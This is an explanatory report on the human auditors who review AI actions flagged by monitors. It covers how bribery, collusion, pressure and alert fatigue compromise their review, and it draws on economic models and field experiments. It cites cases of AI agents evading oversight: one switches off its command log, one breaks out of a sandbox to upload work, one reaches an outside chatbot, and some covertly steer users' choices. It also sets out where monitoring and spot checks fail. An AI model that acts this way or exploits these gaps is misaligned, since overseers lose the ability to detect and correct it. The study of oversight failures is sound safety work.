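# Auditor trustworthiness, insider risk and pressure to approve flagged AI actions

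## How people review flagged AI actions, and four ways the review can be compromised

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They write and run code, search files, start experiments and contact other computers. The companies that build the most capable agents also use them in their own work, including training and testing new models. An agent with that access can do harm, either by mistake or because training gave it aims its makers did not intend. The companies therefore use a software monitor, usually another AI model, to read what an agent does and flag actions that may be harmful. A person then reviews the flagged actions.

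That person is the auditor. An auditor can approve an action, block it, dismiss the flag or escalate it to people with the authority to investigate. The review depends on the auditor being attentive and willing to do the job properly. People in comparable jobs have sometimes taken bribes, done favours for colleagues, given way to deadlines or stopped reading warnings that are nearly always false. Researchers who study auditor trustworthiness try to find out how often such failures happen, what causes them and which safeguards help. Their work overlaps with the study of insider risk, meaning harm by people who misuse access that their organisation gave them.

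### The life of one flag

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests. The agent finds that part of the delay comes from a running log of commands and switches the log off. The tests now run faster, but the agent's own commands are no longer recorded.

A monitor reads the transcript of the session and flags it. Human reviewers then usually examine what the monitor flagged, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

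Most flags never reach a person. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a chain of filters. One model discards common kinds of false alarm, a second tool summarizes the remaining transcripts, and a researcher reads the summaries and a few full transcripts. The first model could discard the flag on the switched-off log without any human decision. Anthropic had tested its monitor on staged attacks, but not the filter behind it. GovAI similarly criticizes the company for reporting the share of staged attacks that the monitor flags but not the share that reaches a human reader.

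If the flag survives, it goes to a human auditor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The auditor opens the summary and reads the agent's explanation that the log was slowing the tests. The explanation is true, which is part of what makes the decision difficult. The auditor either closes the flag as harmless or escalates it, in which case someone pauses the agent, restores the log and looks for whatever else the agent did.

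Pistillo and colleagues divide the time between an action and its remedy into three lags: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. They illustrate the lags with an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began, so most of the delay fell between review and remedy.

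### Review before the action and review after it

In the log example, the auditor gave a verdict after the log was already off. GovAI calls this offline monitoring, where "approving" an action can only mean closing the flag as harmless. The auditor still controls whether anyone turns the log back on and whether the agent keeps working.

The alternative is to require approval before the agent acts. Anthropic also described this kind of review, in which the employee using its coding agent usually has to approve any command outside a list of permitted ones. The company considered this a weak safeguard because even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request could defeat the review, and most users had set code changes and simple commands to go through automatically.

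Asking for approval before each action also gives the reviewer a narrow view. OpenAI has described an agent that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. A person reviewing those steps one at a time might well have approved most of them. OpenAI concluded that approving single actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days, and that the whole run needs monitoring.

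Whether auditors review an action before or after it happens affects the harm a corrupt decision can do, as well as the speed of the work. An auditor who corruptly approves an action beforehand lets that one action through, but the monitor may still flag what follows. Corruptly closing a case afterwards is worse because it marks the episode as examined and harmless, which leaves colleagues little reason to reopen it.

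### Error and compromise

Suppose the auditor closes the flag on the missing log, and the agent was in fact hiding something. If she read the transcript carefully but did not understand what the missing log meant, she made an honest error. The review was compromised if she understood and kept quiet, or if she missed it only because she had stopped reading what she signed.

Accountancy has long had a formula for this. One of the two most cited definitions of audit quality, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, comes from a 1981 paper by DeAngelo, who defined it as the joint probability that an accountant discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it. As a product:

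P(breach comes to light) = P(accountant discovers it) × P(accountant reports it, having discovered it)

Ignorance makes an auditor less likely to spot a harmful action, and a bribe makes an auditor less likely to report it. An auditor who spots 60% of harmful actions and reports all of those lets through as many as one who spots every harmful action but reports only 60%. However, the ignorant auditor lets through actions that are hard to see, while the bribed auditor lets through the ones somebody wanted missed. The bribed auditor is therefore much more useful to an attacker who needs only one action to succeed.

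Inattention doesn't fit the formula well. An auditor who has stopped reading fails at discovery, as a beginner does, but she already has the skill, so more training would not help her. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish a reviewer whose competence has decayed from one who is still competent but defers to the automated aid. It makes more sense to class the inattentive auditor with the compromised ones, because the problem is how she uses her judgment, not the judgment itself.

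Research on containing untrusted AI often assumes a trusted human auditor, who recognises a harmful action on inspection and reports it.

### Four forms of compromise

A bribed or recruited auditor works for someone else. A stranger offers her a year's salary to close any flag on one particular project, and when the flag about the log arrives, she closes it and notes "performance fix". An auditor might also do this out of conviction, because of a grievance, or because someone has threatened a relative. The recruiter might be a state or a rival company. Anthropic treats the danger as real but more than it can currently handle. Its February report places both state-sponsored insider compromise and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its main protections against theft and misuse of its models. A spy could also apply for the auditor's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor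 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. Those contractors talked to models and did not judge flags, but auditors also go through a hiring process, which a spy might pass.

An auditor who colludes usually does so with someone close at hand. For example, the engineer who runs an agent will miss a bonus if an investigation stops the project, and he and the auditor have covered for each other before. Over lunch, he mentions that the problem in the logs is nothing. She closes the flag, and the next month he does not ask why her own agent has such broad permissions. Neither of them has proposed anything, and such tacit agreements are hard to prove. Collusion doesn't require payment, though it can become bribery when one side pays. The other party may even be a second auditor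 who was supposed to check the first.

Pressure can lead an auditor to approve a flagged action she has doubts about, even if she has made no deal with anyone. Suppose a new model is due out on Friday, 300 flags are open, and her manager has said that the queue "needs to be at zero" by Thursday night. She has doubts about the log for one flag. Escalating it would hold up the release, and she would have to defend the delay to more senior people with only a suspicion to go on, so she closes the flag. This is undue pressure, which pushes towards approval whatever the evidence says. The manager may never have asked her to overlook anything, and may sincerely believe that the flags were properly reviewed.

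The habituated auditor is under no pressure, but she has stopped paying close attention. She has closed some 400 flags about changed logs, all harmless, and she closes this one in four seconds. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its employees' lack of caution in approving commands, saying that the overwhelming majority of such reviews turn up nothing malicious. This decline in attention is usually called alert fatigue. A related problem in organisations is the normalization of deviance, in which a whole group comes to accept a known warning sign because nothing bad has yet followed it.

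The pressure can also come from the agent under review. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes how an agent submits its work with its own account of what it did and why, and how reviewers tend to accept that account. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, an agent that wanted a flag closed might only need to write a persuasive explanation.

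### Why a good record proves little

For arithmetic reasons, a company cannot find its compromised auditors by counting how often each one is right.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The 90% is close to the 91% that Anthropic reported for its own monitor on 187 staged attacks. The other numbers in this example are invented.

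| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 98,991 | 100,000 |

If a monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in a hundred, more than 99% of its flags are thus false. Security engineers call this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000 for even half of its flags to be correct.

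Suppose three hypothetical auditors each review the 1,009 flags. The first approves everything without reading it. The second is honest and skilled, and she escalates eight of the nine real flags and, out of caution, 20 of the harmless ones. The third is equally skilled, but someone has paid her to close one of the real flags she would otherwise have escalated.

| Auditor | Real flags escalated (of 9) | Harmless flags escalated (of 1,000) | Verdicts that are right |
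|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Careful and honest | 8 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Careful and bribed | 7 | 20 | 97.8% |

The auditor who does no work has the best record. The bribed auditor's record is only a tenth of a percentage point worse than the honest auditor's, a difference that normal week-to-week variation would hide.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because they are calculated as if someone knew the truth about every flag. In practice, the auditor's verdict is often the only one. If she escalates a harmless action, an investigator soon finds and records her mistake, but if she closes a harmful one, the mistake is discovered only if the harm is. Careful auditors therefore make most of the visible errors. Brydon (2019), in *Brydon Review Final Report*, a review of British company auditing, called audit a "credence good", something whose true quality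 is unknown at the point of use. This description fits the review of AI agents at least as well.

Better scoring solves part of the problem. Gan and Gan recommend recording misses and false alarms separately, on cases whose answers other people have already established. That would expose the auditor who approves everything, because she escalates none of the real flags. It would do much less to expose the bribed auditor, because she differs from her honest colleague on only one flag and will do well on any test of cases nobody has paid her to close.

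The odds are the same for spot checks. If a second person re-examined 50 of the 982 flags that the bribed auditor closed that week, the chance of drawing the one that mattered would be about 5%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside inspectors examine the queues, the filters and the logs of how past flags were handled. Such logs would show a flag that waited too long or one that a filter threw away, but a closure made for a bribe would look like any other.

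Filtering flags before they reach the auditor makes laziness easier to detect. A filter that removed 95% of the harmless flags and lost one of the nine real ones would leave the auditor with 58 flags, and approving all of them would be right only 86% of the time. However, no person would ever review the harmful action that the filter lost.

### Borrowing evidence from other trades

There is almost no direct evidence about the people who review AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that outsiders have tested the monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but no one is known to have run a comparable test of the human reviewers. Other industries have been checking dangerous or valuable work for much longer and have kept records. For that reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation, nuclear power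 and chemical processing to a generic AI company pieced together from public documents.

Findings borrowed from other fields can be uncertain even within those fields. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. Relying on the tool may have eroded the doctors' skill, but the study was observational, so a change in effort or in the mix of patients could have produced some of the drop.

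For a finding from another field to apply to AI review, real problems should be about as rare among the warnings. Inspectors who find a violation on every second visit do not become habituated the way a reviewer does when only nine flags in a thousand are real. It should also take about as long to learn whether a decision was right. If the finding concerns bribery or pressure, someone should have about as much to gain from approval. A factory owner's gain from a clean certificate may be a poor guide to what a state would pay for access to a leading AI company.

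The hardest condition to meet is that the system under inspection is not trying to deceive the inspector. Help Net Security points out that one of the methods Carlucci and colleagues borrowed assumes that variation in a system comes from people doing their best under pressure, which is false if an agent is gaming its controls. Much of the evidence from cockpits and hospital wards has the same limit, since a faulty engine part can't mislead an inspector with a plausible explanation. Company accounts and factory audits are closer comparisons because the party under inspection can prepare for the visit, hide evidence and offer the inspector a bribe.

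## Economic models of bribed and colluding auditors

Economists have studied bribed inspectors, usually police, tax officials or company accountants, since the 1970s. Their models assume the inspector decides by comparing two sums of money. This leaves out much of what motivates real people, but it lets a company estimate how large a bribe its review could withstand and whether higher pay or more checking would help more.

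### Three parties and a hidden payment

In the standard model, a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent because the principal cannot. Tirole set out this structure in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. In AI review, the principal is the company and the supervisor is the auditor. The economists' "agent" is whoever gains when a flag closes, usually the engineer whose project is at stake, not the AI agent.

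In Tirole's example, a worker in a workshop makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who can't tell a good part from a bad one. If no money changes hands in secret, the owner can simply pay the supervisor a fixed salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and cut the worker's pay for every fault the supervisor reports.

The scheme fails once the worker and supervisor can trade in secret. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker will pay the supervisor part of that amount for a better report, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. In this example, the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that this result is extreme. An owner who later observes something related to the true quality of the parts can tie the supervisor's pay to it. An AI company will often lack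 such evidence, since few wrongly closed flags are discovered.

The company can also pay auditors for justified escalations. Suppose an engineer will lose a $40,000 bonus if the auditor escalates a flag on his project. He would pay the auditor up to $40,000 to stay silent, so the company has to make a justified escalation worth at least that much to her. This works best when the auditor can hide evidence but can't invent it, as with a transcript that an investigator can reread.

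However, too high a reward invites a different fraud. If the company pays $60,000 for each justified escalation, the engineer and the auditor can stage a violation together. The engineer loses $40,000, the auditor collects $60,000, and they share the $20,000 difference. A reward below $40,000 would remove this incentive, but the pair would then gain by hiding real violations. The company is unlikely to know the engineer's stake precisely enough to avoid both frauds, and it knows even less about what a foreign state would pay.

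Rewards for refusing bribes also go to auditors who would have reported anyway. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) consider a principal who doesn't know which auditors are honest and so has to reward all of them. If one auditor in 50 is corruptible, the company pays 50 people to change the behaviour of one. It may be cheaper to tolerate some collusion and accept weaker deterrence. That makes sense for padded expenses, but much less sense when a single closed flag could hide a serious attack.

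### When honesty pays

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, propose two remedies for corruption among people who enforce laws. One is to make enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation, which rewards enforcers for results. The other is to pay enforcers well and monitor them, so that a corrupt one has a good job to lose.

Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives the algebra for the second remedy. An auditor earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. Someone offers her a bribe *b*. If she takes it, the company finds out with probability *p*, in which case she loses both the bribe and the job. Her expected income is then:

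- if she refuses: *w*
- if she accepts: *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*)

Write *R* for what dismissal costs her, *w* − *v*. Refusing pays at least as well as accepting when

*pR* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b*

If the bribe is $50,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, *R* has to be at least 0.9 × $50,000 / 0.1 = $450,000. If the chance of detection is 50%, the minimum falls to $50,000.

| Chance of detection | What dismissal must cost her, for a $50,000 bribe |
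|---|---|
| 5% | $950,000 |
| 10% | $450,000 |
| 25% | $150,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 |
| 90% | about $5,600 |

*R* covers everything she would lose over the rest of her career, including her reputation. Suppose *R* consists only of extra pay and she expects to stay for five years. At 10% detection, the company would have to pay her $90,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere. It would have to pay every auditor this premium, since it can't know which one a briber will approach. At 50% detection, the premium falls to $10,000.

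Improving detection lowers the required *R* most when the detection rate is low. Going from 10% to 11% lowers it by about $45,000, compared with about $2,000 for going from 50% to 51%. A company that rarely catches anyone should therefore spend on checking before it spends on pay. The spot check described earlier has a 5% chance of drawing the flag that matters, so it would deter a $50,000 bribe only if dismissal cost the auditor close to a million dollars. This assumes the second reader always recognises the problem.

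These figures are somewhat optimistic. If the auditor can keep the bribe after the company dismisses her, the condition becomes *pR* ≥ *b*, which raises the required *R* to $500,000 at 10% detection and $100,000 at 50%. Larger bribes are also harder to deter. Even if she would lose the bribe when caught, an auditor with $150,000 to lose will refuse $50,000 only if the chance of detection is at least 25%, and $2 million only if it is at least 93%. No salary is likely to protect a company against a buyer with a state's budget.

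Taken literally, the same formula can support the opposite policy of enormous penalties and almost no checking. Olken explains that this could cost an employer nothing if it sells the job for the value of the extra pay, so that over a career the official earns only the market wage. But an employer that has collected such fees is tempted to dismiss people without cause and sell their jobs again. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* points out that simple economic theories of crime imply almost no monitoring of staff, yet firms spend considerable resources on detecting employee crime.

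Field evidence fits the formula fairly well. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies, where high prices suggest kickbacks. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of a crackdown, then rose again to 10% below their old level. Better-paid purchasing officers got significantly lower prices only in that later phase, when checking had eased but not stopped. The formula predicts this pattern, because a good salary is hardly at risk when detection is very unlikely, and even a modest one is enough to deter bribery when detection is nearly certain.

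Audits do not always lead to punishment, though. Olken also describes his own experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, which raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. The government's auditors do not seem to have been thoroughly corrupt, because their scores partly agreed with those of independent engineers. They found problems in 90% of villages, but most were bad paperwork that would not support a punishment. Officials' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on the audited projects, and the auditors did not look into this.

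So *p* has to be the chance that the company detects the bribe, proves it and acts on it. If a company rereads half of all closed flags but can prove corruption in only 40% of the corrupt closures it rereads, *p* is 20% and the required *R* rises from $50,000 to $200,000.

The chance of detection can also depend on colleagues. In a variant that Olken presents, it equals the share of officials who are honest. With $50,000 to lose and a $50,000 bribe on offer, an auditor refuses if more than half of her colleagues are honest and accepts if fewer than half are. Two teams with identical pay and rules could therefore end up with one entirely honest and the other entirely corrupt. A short crackdown or lapse could have a permanent effect if it moves a team past the halfway point.

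### A cheap insider and a costly outsider

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who rely on audit reports about a manager who knows more than they do. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and, by assumption, never collude. The best contract may use internal auditors routinely and external auditors at random.

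The outsider's visits can be infrequent but should be unpredictable. If the manager and the internal auditor knew which reports the outsider would check, they would tell the truth in those and collude on the rest. When visits are random, the internal auditor risks losing their job with every false report.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how many closed flags an outsider has to reread. An engineer and an auditor will each lose $200,000 if the company learns that she covered up what his AI agent did. The outsider rereads a random share of closed flags and always finds the truth. The engineer will offer the auditor up to $200,000, which he pays only if the flag stays closed. By the honesty condition, the outsider has to reread half of all closed flags to prevent the deal.

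Suppose the company doubles the engineer's penalty to $400,000. He will then pay up to $400,000 for silence, and the outsider has to reread two-thirds of closed flags instead of half. Doubling the *auditor's* penalty instead would reduce the share from half to one-third. Kofman and Lawarree find the same effect of punishing the engineer in their full model, where a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he can offer and so the cost of preventing collusion. Even if punishments could be unlimited, maximum deterrence would not be the best policy. This suggests that a company should be careful about threatening engineers with very heavy penalties over flagged actions when it has few ways of checking the people who review them.

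The weak point is the assumption that the outsider can't be corrupted. The next section describes an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat that examines what happens when the inspected firm pays the outsider. In theory, adding more layers of auditors may not help either. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians who monitor one another, have no ethical motives, and can each strike a bargain with the next. Punishing a neighbour destroys value that the two could share, so they agree to skip the punishment. Monitoring then becomes impossible unless rewards or penalties are unlimited. A chain of auditors therefore needs at least one member who is hard to bribe, such as a person with a conscience or someone whom the others can't identify or contact.

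### Secretly ordering violations

In the cases so far, the auditor knows the truth and takes a bribe to hide it. An engineer could also pay her in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this kind of deal to the three-party model. An auditor who accepts it has no knowledge of a bad action to conceal, and from the outside she looks the same as one who has stopped reading.

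*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a way to pay a human monitor to be attentive when nobody else can observe whether she is. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) introduces the idea with a restaurant example, in which Ann hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

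Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Suppose his wage is $100, counting takes effort he values at $10, and Ann takes money on one night in five. If he counts, he always earns his wage and nets $90. If he always reports that the till is fine without counting, he earns $80 on average. But if she takes money on only one night in 20, he earns $95 on average without counting, so the scheme fails.

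Rahman deals with rare tests by paying more for correctly reporting the rarer answer. In his formal example, Robinson watches a worker called Friday. The principal usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction. If nine in ten instructions are to work, the principal pays Robinson $1.11 for correctly reporting "worked" and $10 for correctly reporting "shirked". Watching costs Robinson $1 of effort.

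1. If Robinson watches and tells the truth, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = $2 on average, or $1 after his effort.
2. If he doesn't watch and always reports "worked", he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = $1, with no effort to subtract.
3. If he doesn't watch and always reports "shirked", he earns 0.1 × 10 = $1.

At these rates he is indifferent between watching and guessing, so any increase makes watching the better choice. If the principal doubles both payments, watching nets him $3 and guessing nets him $2. An outsider who wants him to report "worked" every time would then have to offer more than $1. At ten times the original payments, watching nets $19 and guessing nets $10, so the bribe would have to exceed $9. A supervisor bribed to stay silent about everything gives up the valuable rewards for reporting the violations his employer ordered.

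The protection disappears when the briber can point to one particular case. Rahman acknowledges that his contract is vulnerable to collusion. If Friday reveals his instruction, Robinson can report the right answer without watching, and neither of them has to work. An amended contract removes Friday's reason to reveal the instruction for free. With only one worker, nothing can stop Robinson from buying it, but a contract with a second worker could resist collusion.

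A company that copied the scheme literally would also penalize some honest reports. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the mismatch. This never happens in the model, because the scheme deters all theft. In practice, a stranger who offers an auditor money to close a flag reveals that the violation is real, and under the literal contract the auditor would then earn her pay only by closing the flag. The company would therefore have to reward reports of confirmed genuine violations as well. It could also send some fake bribers. If half of all offers were traps, an auditor who accepted one would face at least a 50% chance of detection, however rarely the company reread her work.

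Airports test their screeners by adding images of bombs to the X-ray display, one of several planted tests that Rahman cites. Such tests discourage inattention, but they do little against a targeted bribe unless the auditor is also unsure whether the offer is genuine.

### Motives the models leave out

The models cover much of what people have tried against collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods into five groups. The right-hand column of the table below restates each in terms of the honesty condition.

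| Group | Typical tools | Effect on an auditor who might collude |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans, imprisonment | Raise *R* |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, rewards, hotlines | Raise *p*, since either partner may talk |
| Monitoring and auditing | Audits, statistical screening | Raise *p* |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on signalling, new entrants | Makes a deal harder to strike or enforce |
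| Governance | Declarations, oversight bodies, staff rotation | Raises *p* and breaks up long relationships |

Most of these tools work best on someone who weighs gain against risk. An auditor who helps a foreign government out of conviction may not want money and may not much mind being dismissed. The condition still formally holds if *b* stands for how much she values the cause, but the company can't estimate that value or offer her enough to outweigh it.

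Threats are worse than bribes. If a criminal will harm her brother unless she closes a flag, she complies when the harm matters more to her than her expected loss from being caught, *pR*. With a 10% chance of detection and $450,000 to lose, *pR* is only $45,000, and few people would value their brother's safety at less than that. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who can retaliate against an informant. If the principal acts only when someone reports, the agent can work out from an investigation who reported. A company could weaken the threat by also investigating some projects that nobody has escalated.

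The models are too pessimistic about ordinary employees. Many people would refuse $50,000 even if nobody could find out, because they would be ashamed to take it. Loyalty to an employer also makes people more likely to refuse, but loyalty to a friend on the flagged project makes them less likely to.

Favours between colleagues are small but very hard to detect. If a favour is worth $2,000 to an auditor and the chance of detection is 1%, she must stand to lose $198,000 before refusing makes financial sense, the same amount as for a $22,000 bribe with a 10% chance of detection. Tirole thought that most hidden payments take the form of favours, because a favour leaves no evidence that a principal could use. For example, foremen cover for workers who keep the shop peaceful, and defence contractors hire the officials they used to deal with. Supervisors tend to side with the people they watch,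 partly because they spend more time with them than with the principal, and partly because those people know what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept the bargain. An organisation can respond with impersonal rules that leave the auditor no discretion to trade, such as automatically sending every flag about a disabled log to an investigator.

All of this assumes that the employer wants the truth. If the auditor's manager would rather not know, the chance that anyone punishes a false closure falls towards zero, and no value of *R* is large enough. The auditor then needs no bribe to close a case falsely, because escalating it would put her career at risk. Rahman's scheme has the same weakness, since an employer can avoid paying the reward by denying that it ordered the violation. A sealed record of the planted cases, held by someone outside the company, would prevent that,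 but it would not help if the managers never wanted a working test.

The problem changes again when the audited party is an AI system. It has no salary to lose, and Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy, modify or restart a sanctioned system at almost no cost. It usually can't pay an auditor either, though a person who profits from its work can. It is more likely to sway the auditor with a persuasive explanation, and the honesty condition has no term for an honest auditor who is mistaken.

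Ordering violations, by contrast, is easier with an AI system than with Friday. A company can tell an agent in a closed test environment to switch off a log, and repeat this a thousand times without paying anyone. But if the agent's transcript mentions the instruction, or if staged violations look even slightly different from real ones, an auditor can learn to catch the tests and ignore everything else.

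## Experiments on single reviewers: who pays them, false alarms and near misses

Experiments can test the economists' predictions about money and checking, as well as study lapses of attention, which the economists' models leave out. Almost none of these experiments involve AI. The trial mentioned earlier, in which AI agents swayed people's choices, tested ordinary users rather than auditors. Participants in the older experiments measured factory smoke, searched X-rays or sorted coloured dots. How far their results apply to AI review depends on how similar the tasks are.

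### A market for pollution audits

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an outside audit every year. An audit firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Normally, the factory chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for two years.

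The old system had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories and pollution auditors said before the experiment that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories in the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that average price, many audit firms can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

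The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an audit firm at random.
2. A central fund paid the firm a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
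4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the audit firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some factories in the old system, without warning the audit firms that this might happen. The table shows the results for soot and dust in chimney gases.

| Share of factories | According to the pollution auditors | On re-measurement |
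|---|---|---|
| Old system, over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Pollution auditors in the old system mostly invented readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end false reporting, as the 39% in the last row shows.

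Audit firms that worked in both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. That is encouraging for an AI company, which has no reliable way to tell in advance which of its auditors are honest.

The new system also reduced pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one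 and a half times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which hints that pay had an effect, but this is a comparison over time, not between randomly assigned groups. Audit firms in the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-measurement at one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a check matters by itself.

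Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. Without checks, a pollution auditor could take a higher fee and still measure nothing, or return some of the fee to the factory. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors even with checks. A company that copied only one part could not cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that the part works alone.

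Random assignment is the easiest part to copy. Software can draw an auditor for each flag, so that engineers never know who will review their agents. The equivalent of an adequate fee is enough time for each review. In the earlier example with 1,009 flags a week, a single auditor working 40 hours has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, the company is allowing too little time, just as a factory pays too little when it offers 24,000 rupees for an audit that costs 40,000.

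Re-measurement is harder to copy in transcript review, partly because a second reading gives another opinion rather than a number, as it does for a chimney. Violations in Gujarat were also very common, and a pollution auditor who invented 20 readings, each with an independent 20% chance of being checked, had a 99% chance that at least one would be re-measured. An auditor who closes one flag for a bribe faces only a 20% chance of a check, so by the honesty condition, dismissal would have to cost her four times the bribe.

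The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might weaken later, for example if the people who re-measure pollution began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

### Bias that the reviewer doesn't notice

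Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgments shifted easily once they were affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgments were consistent with what they said publicly, which indicates that they believed their own biased assessments, unlike a pollution auditor who knowingly reports a measurement he never took.

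Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called this process "moral seduction" in an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). The theory is meant to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In DeAngelo's formula, a bribe lowers the chance that an auditor reports a problem, while sincere bias lowers the chance that she discovers it. Suppose an auditor has worked beside an engineering team for a year and thinks its members are careful. When their agent switches off a log, she is convinced by the explanation that this improves performance, but would be less convinced if it came from a team she didn't know. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor a threat of dismissal would help much, because she already thinks she is being accurate and isn't aware of doing anything wrong.

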